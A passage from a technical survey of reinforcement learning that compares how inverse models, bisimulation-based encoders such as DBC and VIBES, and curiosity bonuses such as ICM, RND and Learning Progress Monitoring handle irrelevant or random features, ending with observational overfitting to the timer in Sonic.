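| Multi-step inverse model | 0.870 | 0.733 |
| Strength of statistical link to the action | 0.919 | 0.403 |

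These results point to a problem with the training data more than with inverse models themselves. The inverse model in the comparison learned only from the wave-like movements, not from the runs with random actions. PPE picks its paths at random, so a bell could not have influenced its choices. The danger is greatest for an agent that learns from someone else's recordings and cannot intervene.

IBD relies on random actions, which can be dangerous on a physical robot. Its test in step 3 also misses any measurement whose average level responds to the actions but whose step-to-step changes do not. When Liu and colleagues added six such measurements to the reaching task, IBD found none of them. They then added a second test that compared average levels, and it found all six. A camera image has no separate entry for each object, so IBD would first need an encoder that provides one.

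### Control and relevance

Knowing exactly what an agent controls isn't enough to determine what it needs to observe. A robot's shadow responds to every movement the robot makes but matters for hardly any task. An agent waiting to cross a road, by contrast, needs to watch the cars even though it may have no influence on them.

The usual Ex-BMDP assumes that the reward depends only on the endogenous state and the action, so it excludes tasks where the reward depends on exogenous noise such as traffic. Efroni and colleagues also allow such rewards. PPE's paths still take the agent everywhere it can go, and a second algorithm then learns from complete observations which actions lead to high reward. The final policy has to detect the cars in the full image, without help from the compact encoder. This approach also fails if a car can knock the agent over, because the noise then affects the endogenous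 state.

The sign in the much simpler T-maze raises the same difficulty. No action changes the sign or the position of the goal, so a representation trained with an inverse model need not keep either. An agent that received only the controllable part of each observation could determine its exact position in the corridor but not which way to turn, and would average a reward of 1.95 at the junction.

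## Representations that keep what predicts reward

The sign in the T-maze shows which turn will earn 4, so an encoder trained to predict rewards should keep it, even though no action can change it. Such an encoder should also keep the cars at a road crossing but drop the robot's shadow, which doesn't help predict reward. The encoder has to keep whatever helps predict later rewards as well as the next one, because the reward that the sign predicts comes 50 steps later. Bisimulation makes this requirement precise.

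### States that behave alike

A bisimulation groups states so that, for each action, any two states in the same group give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. Many groupings meet these conditions, including the useless one that puts every state in its own group. The most useful is the coarsest, which merges as many states as the conditions allow. An agent that knows only its current group can still earn the best possible return.

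Exact groups are fragile, since a difference of 0.001 in reward is enough to separate two states. The bisimulation metric measures how different two states are instead. In the form that Luo and colleagues use, it is the distance d that satisfies

d(x₁, x₂) = max [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γW(x₁, x₂, a) ],

where R is the reward and the maximum runs over the actions a. W is the Wasserstein distance, which compares where the action leads. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other.

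In an example T-maze with γ = 0.9, the walls are painted randomly and the state includes the goal's side. Two junction states have the goal in the north, but one has red walls and the other blue. Every action earns the same reward in both states, and no later reward depends on the colour, so the distance between them is 0.

Two junction states with the goal on opposite sides are 4.1 apart, because turning north earns 4 in one and −0.1 in the other and ends the episode in both. Standing still gives 0.9 × 4.1 = 3.69, which is below the maximum. The two versions of the maze are 3.69 apart one cell before the junction and 0.02 apart 50 moves before it. With γ = 0.99, the distance at 50 moves is 2.48. If an action led to the north version of the junction with probability 0.7 from one state and 0.3 from another, 0.4 of the probability would have to move a distance of 4.1, so W would be 1.64.

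Luo and colleagues prove that in an Ex-BMDP, two observations with the same endogenous state always have distance 0, whatever the noise. The proof starts with a distance of 0 between all observations and applies the equation repeatedly. Two observations with the same endogenous state have equal rewards, so the first term stays at 0. The endogenous state develops independently of the noise, so their possible next observations can be paired such that each pair again shares an endogenous state, which keeps the second term at 0.

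### Turning the definition into a loss

DeepMDP, a method from 2019, trains the encoder φ to make two predictions. In the version that Luo and colleagues tested, the losses are

(R̂(φ(x), a) − r)² and −ln P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a).

The model R̂ predicts the reward, and P̂ predicts the next code the encoder will output, which is known as self-prediction. If both models are exactly right, observations with the same code have the same rewards and the same chances of leading to each next code, so the codes define a bisimulation. It need not be the coarsest one, because an encoder that also records details irrelevant to reward, such as every duck on a pond, can meet these conditions.

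*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) presents deep bisimulation for control (DBC), a method that trains an encoder to reproduce the bisimulation metric.

1. The agent acts and stores each observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. The program draws a batch of stored transitions and pairs each one with another at random.
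3. For each pair, a learned model predicts the next codes as Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The distance between them is W₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²).
4. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce (‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂)². This moves the distance between the two codes towards the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predictions.
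5. It also updates the policy, using SAC, and the prediction model.

Taking a maximum over actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC approximates a policy-dependent metric, which compares only what happens under the agent's current policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, this metric converges as the policy improves towards the optimum. But Luo and colleagues show that the metric may not filter out noise even when the policy is optimal. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.9 now or 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9 these are equally good, so a policy that takes the early reward at red walls and waits at blue ones is optimal. The metric then puts the red and blue states 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 apart, although the colour is irrelevant.

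A poor policy can cause the opposite error. If the agent tosses a coin at the T-maze's junction, its expected reward is 1.95 wherever the goal is, so the policy-dependent distance between the two goals is 0. DBC's use of sampled rewards doesn't help, because half of all pairs have rewards that differ by 4.1 whether or not the goals match, so the reward term averages 2.05 either way. DeepMDP avoids this problem because its reward model also receives the action, so the representation must encode the goal's side to predict the reward for turning north.

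### Before the first reward

All these methods learn what matters from rewards, so they can learn little until the agent finds some. Suppose the path beside the pond has a reward only at its far end, and the agent has never got there, so every reward so far is 0. An encoder that gives every image the same code then satisfies DBC's loss perfectly, because any two images have the same code, reward and predicted next code. It satisfies DeepMDP's losses too. An agent that relies on these codes to explore can't tell which parts of the path are new.

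*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues more generally that bisimulation may miss features the agent needs for control if the reward doesn't depend on them in an informative way. In the combination-lock experiments by Efroni and colleagues, where a random sequence of actions almost never reaches the reward, the bisimulation method failed even on a five-step lock.

Luo and colleagues' scores for swinging up a pole are harder to interpret. With coloured videos in the background, DBC averaged 753 out of 1,000 when rewards were frequent and 0 when they were sparse, while SAC averaged 848 and 706. But with sparse rewards, DBC averaged 732 on a clean background, and MICo, another metric method, averaged 733 with the videos. These methods can therefore learn from sparse rewards if random actions find a reward often enough, which is practically impossible in a long lock.

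Some variants give the encoder something to learn before then. The published version of DBC-normed, a successor to DBC, adds an intrinsic reward and an inverse model. Luo and colleagues removed both to study the metric by itself.

### Does the metric help?

Most metric-learning agents also train their encoder in other ways, so a good score may not be due to the metric. Luo and colleagues therefore compared five of these methods with plain SAC and DeepMDP on 370 combinations of task and noise. The five methods differ mainly in how they approximate the metric.

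- DBC uses the loss described above, together with DeepMDP's two losses.
- DBC-normed also limits the length of the codes.
- MICo replaces the Wasserstein distance with the distance between the next observations that the agent actually recorded.
- SimSR gives every code length 1, compares codes by the angle between them, and includes self-prediction.
- RAP corrects the reward difference for randomness in the agent's choice of actions.

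Of the 370 combinations, 230 used lists of sensor readings and 140 used images. The researchers ran each agent for about two million steps, with 12 runs per combination for readings and five for images. These are average scores over 20 tasks for the readings and 14 for the images, with the same kind of noise in training and testing:

| Method | Readings plus 32 noise values | Clean images | Greyscale videos | Coloured videos | Pixel noise |
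|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 653 | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 657 | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 424 | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 687 | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 648 | 707 | 709 | **695** | 526 |
| RAP | 543 | **801** | **726** | 618 | **618** |
| SimSR | **844** | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

SAC has no special protection against distractors, yet it lost only 21 points with the greyscale videos that earlier studies of metric learning commonly used. Good scores with those videos are therefore weak evidence that a metric helps. Adding more noise values to the sensor readings made little difference to the best methods. The tasks were harder when a random matrix mixed the readings with the noise, and every method did much worse as that noise grew stronger. Small gaps in the table mean little, because five runs leave wide margins of error on many image tasks.

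Returns don't show whether an encoder has removed the noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured a denoising factor:

(N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the codes of two observations with the same endogenous state but different noise, and N is the average for two observations drawn at random. If P = 1 and N = 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that records only noise scores about 0 and a perfect encoder scores 1. But an encoder that keeps only one relevant bit also scores 1, so the factor is informative only alongside the returns.

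Much of the winning methods' success comes from sources other than the metric. SimSR's results depended heavily on self-prediction, and normalization also matters. Luo and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales each code so that its components have a standard mean and spread, and retested the agents on six sensor tasks with strong noise. DeepMDP's average score rose from 364 to 790, slightly above SimSR's 776, although DeepMDP has no metric loss. RAP did well on images with its published settings, but Luo and colleagues note that these settings almost disable metric learning.

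To isolate the metric's effect, they had a SAC agent collect the data while a separate encoder learned from the metric loss alone, without influencing the agent. All the methods therefore learned from similar data, which matters because the denoising factor depends on which states a policy visits. The metric loss removed some noise, but self-prediction removed more. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement, and adding reward prediction brought little.

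This is strong evidence against the common metric losses, at least for simulated control with SAC. It is weaker evidence against bisimulation itself, because none of the five methods computes the exact metric. Sun and colleagues also warn that a metric depends on an accurate model of the dynamics. Their world model, HRSSM, combines a bisimulation loss with training on partly hidden videos.

### VIBES

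Freed and colleagues avoid distances altogether. Their method, VIBES, replaces the reconstruction objective in Dreamer's world model. At each step, the encoder turns the history of observations and actions into a latent state z. Training maximizes the average of

ln p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − ln q(zₜ | history before t) + ln p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ).

The third term favors latent states that predict the reward. The other two compare two predictions of the next latent state, one from the dynamics model p, which receives only the previous latent state and action, and one from a second network, q, which receives the full history. Freed and colleagues call q the adversary network because it learns to predict as well as possible, which lowers the objective. The name does not refer to an adversary who falsifies observations.

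Suppose the latent state in the T-maze includes the sign when the agent is at the junction, where it is needed to predict the reward, but not when the agent is one cell earlier. From that earlier cell, the dynamics model gives each of the two possible next latent states a probability of 1/2. The adversary network has the sign in its history, so it gives the correct one a probability of 1. The difference in log probability is ln(1/2) − ln 1 ≈ −0.69, a penalty that disappears if the encoder also keeps the sign one cell earlier. The same argument applies to each cell back to the start. Dropping the sign everywhere would also remove the penalty, but then the latent state couldn't predict the reward.

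Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals C − Δ − M, where C is a constant, Δ is the information the history provides about the next latent state and reward beyond what the current latent state provides, and M measures the models' errors. Neither Δ nor M can be negative, so if some encoder and models make both zero, every optimum does too. Grouping histories by their distribution of latent states then gives a bisimulation, meaning that histories in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group. The result also assumes that the training data cover all histories and actions.

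The encoder in VIBES can't meet the condition exactly. It adds Gaussian noise to the latent state, so any value is possible, however unlikely, after any history. Training can only make Δ small, and Freed and colleagues don't derive a limit on how much the remaining error could reduce return.

Nor do the theorems show that the encoder discards distractors. An encoder that copies the entire history into the latent state also has Δ = 0, because the history has nothing left to add. The pressure to discard comes from the latent state's limited capacity. It has 50 components and an average vector of length 1, and the noise in each component has a standard deviation of 0.01. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, it can carry at most

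25 × log₂(1 + 1/(50 × 0.01²)) ≈ 191 bits

per step. That is far less than a detailed video frame contains, but the 20 ducks need only 20 bits and would fit easily. How much the encoder discards is therefore a matter for experiment. The earlier comparison of similar latent states suggests that VIBES discarded most of the background in the indoor scenes, but not all of it.

These were the average scores after 500,000 steps on the easy setting of the Distracting Control Suite, with moving backgrounds and cameras and changing colours. CoRe is a contrastive method from 2021.

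| Task | VIBES | VIBES without adversary network | HRSSM | CoRe | DreamerV3 | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | **844** | 593 | 591 | 798 | 103 | 99 |
| Cartpole, swing up | **696** | 658 | 651 | 499 | 339 | 119 |
| Cheetah, run | **489** | 436 | 454 | 423 | 309 | 62 |
| Finger, spin | 670 | 469 | 688 | **713** | 33 | 10 |
| Reacher, easy | **930** | 925 | 598 | 340 | 332 | 89 |
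| Walker, walk | 574 | 556 | 611 | **744** | 547 | 29 |
| Average | **701** | 606 | 599 | 586 | 277 | 68 |

VIBES has the best average by a statistically significant margin, but CoRe is significantly better at walking. Even without the adversary network, VIBES slightly outscores HRSSM. Freed and colleagues explain that the adversary network's term is constant and can be left out if the dynamics are deterministic and the images reveal the full task state. The term should matter more when a distractor hides part of the robot.

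The largest gap is on the reacher task, where an arm must touch a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods concentrate on what the agent controls and neglect the target, which no action can move. That fits the limits of inverse models but can't fully explain the gap, because DeepMDP also learns to predict rewards and still averaged only 136 on this task in the tests by Luo and colleagues, even with a clean background. RAP averaged 930 with its metric almost disabled.

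In the tests with indoor scenes, VIBES averaged 562 at lifting the cube and 757 at turning the faucet, against DreamerV3's 607 and 851. The differences weren't significant, but six runs each are too few to establish that the methods are equally good. VIBES did, however, have about half as many interactions with the environment. Without the adversary network, its faucet score fell to 364 because two of the six runs failed to learn the task.

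VIBES also works without images. Freed and colleagues trained it to steer a simulated 100-link snake towards a target, using 401 numbers per observation: 99 joint angles, 300 body velocities and two coordinates for the target's relative position. The agent chose four parameters of a wave that set the torque at every joint. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and earned more reward than DreamerV3 and a version of VIBES that reconstructed its observations. The result shows that VIBES can handle long lists of readings, but it provides little evidence about irrelevant ones because the researchers added no distractors.

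### When the task changes

A representation built around one reward can be useless for another. In the maze with randomly painted walls, the ideal encoder gives red and blue walls the same code. Suppose the sign disappears and the goal now lies north whenever the junction's walls are red. A new policy that uses the old encoder receives the same code for both colours, so it averages 1.95 however long it trains. An encoder that keeps only what the agent can control would also discard the colour, because no action changes it.

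VIBES may have made a similar trade-off on the reacher task. Its encoder appears to group positions that differ only by an equal rotation of the arm and target. This saves capacity because the same movements work for every position in a group. But if the next task were to point the arm north, the agent would need the absolute angle, which the encoder seems to have dropped.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES must relearn its representation when the reward changes. They contrast it with large world models trained on video without a particular task, which keep more information but need much more data and capacity. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* likewise concludes that bisimulation suits a known reward better than general pretraining does.

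With the two-encoder design of *JEPA-Bisim*, retraining only the second encoder might be enough after a change of task, provided that the general visual features from the first still include the wall colour. An agent with a single encoder can also recover if it has stored its original images, as DBC does, because they still show the colour. But the agent needs rewards from the new task before it can learn that the colour matters.

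## Why curious agents get stuck on random noise

An agent can't learn what predicts reward until it has received some, and in many tasks random actions almost never lead to any. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this in a nine-room maze from the game Doom. An agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise, and the shortest route took about 270 steps. A standard agent never learned to reach the vest.

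A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent calculates for itself and adds to the task's reward:

r = r(task) + β r(bonus)

The designer chooses β, the weight of the bonus. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts these bonuses into three families. Curiosity bonuses depend on errors, uncertainty or progress in a learned model of the world. Entropy bonuses favour rarely visited states, and competency bonuses depend on how the agent's choices relate to their outcomes.

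The simplest curiosity bonus is a prediction error. The agent trains a forward model f to predict the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a, and its bonus is ‖f(x, a) − x′‖². Errors are large in unfamiliar rooms and shrink as rooms become familiar, so the agent keeps moving to new ones. With a version of this bonus, the Doom agent learned to reach the vest every time. When the route was 350 steps long, it succeeded in about two thirds of the training runs.

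### The noisy television

Suppose one room contains a television whose single pixel is 0 or 1 at random. If the model predicts p, its average squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. More training can't reduce it. Now take a pixel in an ordinary room that is always 1, and suppose each visit moves the prediction halfway to the truth, from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.875. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and then 0.016, so on the third visit the television already pays 16 times as much as the room. The room's bonus approaches 0 while the television's stays at 0.25 forever, so an agent that maximizes this bonus ends up watching television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

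The problem was mainly a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and did not see the problem in any of the games. They then used a nine-room maze with a reward only in the farthest room. PPO without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while PPO with one typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though some still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

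Similar traps can occur without a television. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found one in the Atari game Bank Heist, where a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car enters another maze, the banks move to random places. A curious agent learned to cross repeatedly between mazes while dropping dynamite, because its model could predict neither the banks' locations nor the explosions. It explored less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score was a poor measure of exploration.

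### What data can and can't reduce

Prediction errors mix two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal Bayesian learner,

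expected surprise = information gain + remaining randomness.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to what it observed. Information gain is how much the learner finds out about the environment's fixed rules from the observation. The last term is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew those rules.

For example, a wall may always be red or always be blue, with equal probability. The first look gives 1 bit of surprise, all of it information gain, and later looks give neither. A pixel that the agent knows to be random gives 1 bit of surprise at every look but no information gain. A curious agent should seek only information gain, but its prediction errors reflect both information gain and randomness.

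Real models can also make errors because the network is too small for the task or because training fails to find a good solution. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't inherently random, but it is so hard to predict that the robot could get stuck on it, just as it could on a television.

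### Five bonuses

It also matters whether the television is always on or the agent can switch it on. An agent can treat a permanently flickering screen as exogenous noise, but a screen with a remote control responds to its actions. These are five well-known bonuses and what each needs in order to ignore the screen:

| Method | Bonus | The bonus fades at the screen if |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | (η/2)‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖² | the encoder φ drops the screen |
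| Random network distillation (RND) | ‖ĝ(x′) − g(x′)‖² | the predictor ĝ copies g well on every picture |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of f₁(x, a), …, fₖ(x, a) | all the models learn the same average |
| AMA | ‖f(x, a) − x′‖² − ησ̂²(x, a) | the noise estimate σ̂² is accurate |
| Episodic novelty | distance from x′ to the nearest stored observation | new pictures count as close to old ones |

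The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) supplies the bonus in the Doom maze. Its encoder is trained with a one-step inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it, so training doesn't encourage the encoder to keep what the agent can't affect. With 40% of the image replaced by white noise, the ICM agent still got a perfect score, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled. This filtering fails when the agent has a remote control that changes the channel on a TV. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to record enough of each picture to show the change, and the forward model can't predict the next picture.

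*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which avoids predicting the future. A network g with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, a second network ĝ learns to copy that output, and the agent's bonus is ĝ's error. The correct output depends only on the observation, so it involves no chance. A one-pixel television has two pictures, and the bonus disappears once ĝ has learned both. But a screen with 200 random pixels has about 10⁶⁰ pictures, nearly all of them new to the agent, so the bonus can persist. RND worked very well in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rewards hundreds of steps apart, where the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. However, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trapped both RND and ICM agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the game's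 picture with unrelated photographs.

Ensemble disagreement uses several forward models with different starting weights and different samples of the data, and the bonus is the variance between their predictions. For a random pixel, all the predictions approach 0.5. If each model averages its own resample of n frames, the variance is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after 100 frames, while each model's squared error is still about 0.25. In a version of Burda's maze, this bonus did about as well as prediction error when there was no television and better when there was one. The agent has to train several models, five in these experiments.

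AMA (aleatoric mapping agents) trains a single model to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. It subtracts the predicted variance from the squared error, so the bonus for the random pixel is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. However, the variance estimate learns from the same errors as the prediction. If it is too high for a room that is merely unexplored, the agent can lose its bonus for exploring there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation of randomness from novelty, and that the estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places. AMA did much better than the other bonuses with the photographs, but RND and ICM beat it without them. In Bank Heist, an ICM agent with AMA's variance correction explored more of the maze but scored fewer points.

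Episodic methods store observations from the current episode and reward the agent for reaching something far from all of them. If distance means visual difference, a new television picture is far from the stored observations and earns a reward. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead measures distance by how easily the agent could get from a stored observation to the new one. Changing channels takes a single step, so the new picture should earn little, provided the agent has learned that any picture can follow any other.

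### Rewarding progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both prediction-error curiosity and a remedy for this problem, which was to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that this improvement, known as "learning progress", still has no agreed definition, and the details of how it is defined matter.

One version trains the model on the latest observation and rewards the agent for the drop in error on that same observation. The agent therefore gets rewarded for noise too. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the random pixel shows 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. If the pixel then shows 0, training moves the prediction to 0.495 and the error falls from 0.3025 to 0.245. Each step looks like progress because the error is measured on the observation the model has just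 trained on.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this version in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same 200-pixel pattern, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. These are the model's average errors on the learnable half after 35,000 steps:

| Bonus | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 |
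| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | **1.86** |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07, so the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. One-step progress did worse than random actions, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to its reliance on single noisy samples. Their method, Curiosity-Critic, subtracts a learned estimate of the error that remains after training. The grid has no obstacles, so random wandering works unusually well. Nobody has yet shown how Curiosity-Critic performs on complex images.

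### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduced Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which measures progress on new observations. LPM uses one network, the dynamics model, to predict the next observation, and a second, the error model, to predict how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been.

1. The agent acts, and the program calculates the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error (MSE) on the new observation.
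2. The program stores the transition and, in a short queue, the error.
3. The bonus is the error model's output minus the new error. It is 0 until the queue is full.
4. The program updates the policy with the task's reward plus the weighted bonus.
5. Every N steps, it trains the dynamics model on the stored transitions and the error model on the queue, which holds errors from before this update.

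For the random pixel, the expected old MSE and the new MSE are both 0.25, so the bonus is ln 0.25 − ln 0.25 = 0. If the MSE in a learnable room falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the bonus is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = 0.69. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69, so the agent can keep earning bonuses by refining predictions that are already good.

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good bonus should fade for both. LPM's bonus faded after about 150 training steps and AMA's after about 400. EDT, an episodic method, kept giving larger bonuses for the random digits.

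The second test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed constant noise, and 1,340 when the idle action brought up a random photograph. A third version of the maze had no noise. LPM's reported average of 1,347.6 over the three versions implies that it visited about 1,269 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT's 1,276. This contradicts Hou and colleagues' claim that LPM visited the most places in all three versions. LPM also visited more places with the noisy wall than without it, so chance probably explains some of these differences.

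A third test used Mountain Car, a simple driving task, with an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows the percentage of combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another episodic method.

| Method | No noise | Noise the agent can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | **67.0** |
| Ensemble disagreement | **91.2** | 61.0 |
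| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM ranked fifth of seven methods without noise and first with noise, but its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (14.6 points). ICM's near-total collapse fits the remote-control explanation.

In three Atari games, each played with and without photographs triggered by idle actions, LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. With the photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without the photographs, but its score fell to zero with them.

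### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues call LPM's reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that a larger reward always means the agent learned more. Their theorem proves less than that. It describes an agent that gives each possible model θ a prior probability and then receives data D. The reward is

r = E[ln MSE(θ)] − ln MSE(θ_D),

where the average runs over the prior and θ_D is the model that fits the data best. The theorem assumes that the probability of the data under a model is proportional to MSE(θ)⁻ᶜ for some positive constant c. The reward then equals

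(1/c) (ln p(D | θ_D) − E[ln p(D | θ)]).

The first logarithm is at least as large as its average over the agent's updated beliefs, because no model fits better than θ_D. The second term is at most ln p(D), by Jensen's inequality. Information gain is that average minus ln p(D), so r ≥ (information gain)/c. A small reward therefore guarantees that the agent learned little, but the agent may have learned little even when the reward is large. Hou and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition, the reward is 0 exactly when the information gain is 0.

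The ranking can fail by giving the agent a larger reward for learning less. For example, with c = 1, an agent might give model A a probability of 80% and model B 20%. If new data fit A with a thousandth of B's error, the reward is 0.2 × ln 1000 = 1.38. The agent becomes almost certain of A, which it already thought likely, and gains 0.22 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the data instead fit B with a fifth of A's error, the reward is smaller, 0.8 × ln 5 = 1.29, but the probability of B rises from 20% to 56%, a gain of 0.31 nats.

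The theorem also uses an average over many possible models, whereas LPM's error model averages the recorded errors of a single network. A second theorem is meant to show that averaging over models is necessary, because a reward based on one earlier model could be negative even when the agent learns something. But the reward could be negative only if the earlier model fit the data better than θ_D, which is impossible if θ_D is the best-fitting model, as the paper recommends. The single-model reward could still be 0 while the agent learns, so averaging does matter for the bound. A simpler and better argument for LPM is that it tests each model on observations the model hasn't trained on, so the average reward for pure noise is zero.

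### A shortcut and its bias

Repeatedly retraining a model to measure progress is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues instead tried a pretrained sequence model, which adapts to the history in its input without further training. Their reward measures how much the current observation improves the model's predictions of later observations.

Lasting noise distorts this reward. Each of the 20 ducks on the pond changes places with probability 0.1 per step. Even if the model already knows this rule exactly, without the current image it must predict each duck from the previous image, two steps before the one being predicted, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The current image reduces that to 0.47 bits. The agent therefore earns about 0.21 bits per duck, or 4.2 bits at every step, for watching the ducks, even though the model has nothing left to learn about them. LPM avoids this bias because it compares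 two versions of a model on the same kind of prediction.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of the sequence model's predictions equals information gain in every environment of this general kind. But in a series of separate experiments, where each outcome depends on the action and the hidden rules but not on the previous outcome, their method's reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer.

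### Learnable but useless

Even a perfect measure of learning doesn't show whether the knowledge is worth having. If the television plays the same film every day, LPM rewards the agent for memorizing it. The bonus fades once the agent knows the film, so the distraction wastes time but eventually ends. If the television kept playing new films that the model could learn, the distraction might never end. The task's own reward could draw the agent away, but in a sparse-reward task the agent hasn't found that reward yet.

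Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare bonuses by the evidence they lead an agent to collect. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may go off once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or stay silent forever. At the start, the agent can either ask whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or keep the display on and see random digits and colours with known odds. Both choices bring 2 bits of surprise at first. After that, the active display adds 1 bit with every update and the dark one adds nothing, so an agent that maximizes surprise never asks about the alarm. Over long enough periods, a bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice. So does empowerment, which rewards the agent for keeping influence over what it will observe. But total information gain, without discounting,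 favours the more informative policy when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability.

Filtering out noise can also remove something the agent needs. In the T-maze where the agent must step left to read the sign, the sign is a coin toss in every episode, just like the random pixel. A prediction-error bonus would keep rewarding the agent for looking at the sign, which the task requires. AMA and LPM would stop giving a bonus for looking once their models had learned the odds. An agent that tried to learn where the goal is in the current episode would gain 1 bit from the sign and nothing from a television. But it would first have to learn that the sign and the goal are connected, and in this maze it can learn that only from the reward at the junction.

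## Irrelevant features that shape what an agent learns

Random noise can keep a curious agent away from its task. Other irrelevant features interfere with learning the task itself by influencing the agent's policy, even when they aren't random and hide nothing. In the maze with painted walls, for example, the agent learns to follow the wall colour instead of the sign. Researchers have seen agents pick up similar habits in video games and simulated driving, and have also built adversaries that exploit the same weakness.

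### The clock in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new levels. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and found that the agents relied heavily on the timer in the corner. In a familiar level, the time is a good guide to how far the character has got. Agents that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

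With this part of the screen covered during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a simple convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as the character advances.

Song and colleagues describe such an observation as h(f(s), g(s)), where s is the true state. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, g produces features that differ between levels, and h combines them into one image. Because f and g both depend on s, an agent may be able to act well within a single level using either.

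A small example shows why the training return can't reveal which one the agent uses. Suppose the correct action is a number equal to s, and the agent's action is a weighted sum of its inputs. One input always equals s. In training level i, a second input, which is 0 in all other levels, also equals s. The agent makes no errors in training as long as

w₀ + wᵢ = 1

for every level i, where w₀ is the weight on the reliable input and wᵢ the weight on the level's own input. An agent with w₀ = 1 works everywhere and one with w₀ = 0 fails in every new level, but their training returns are equally perfect.

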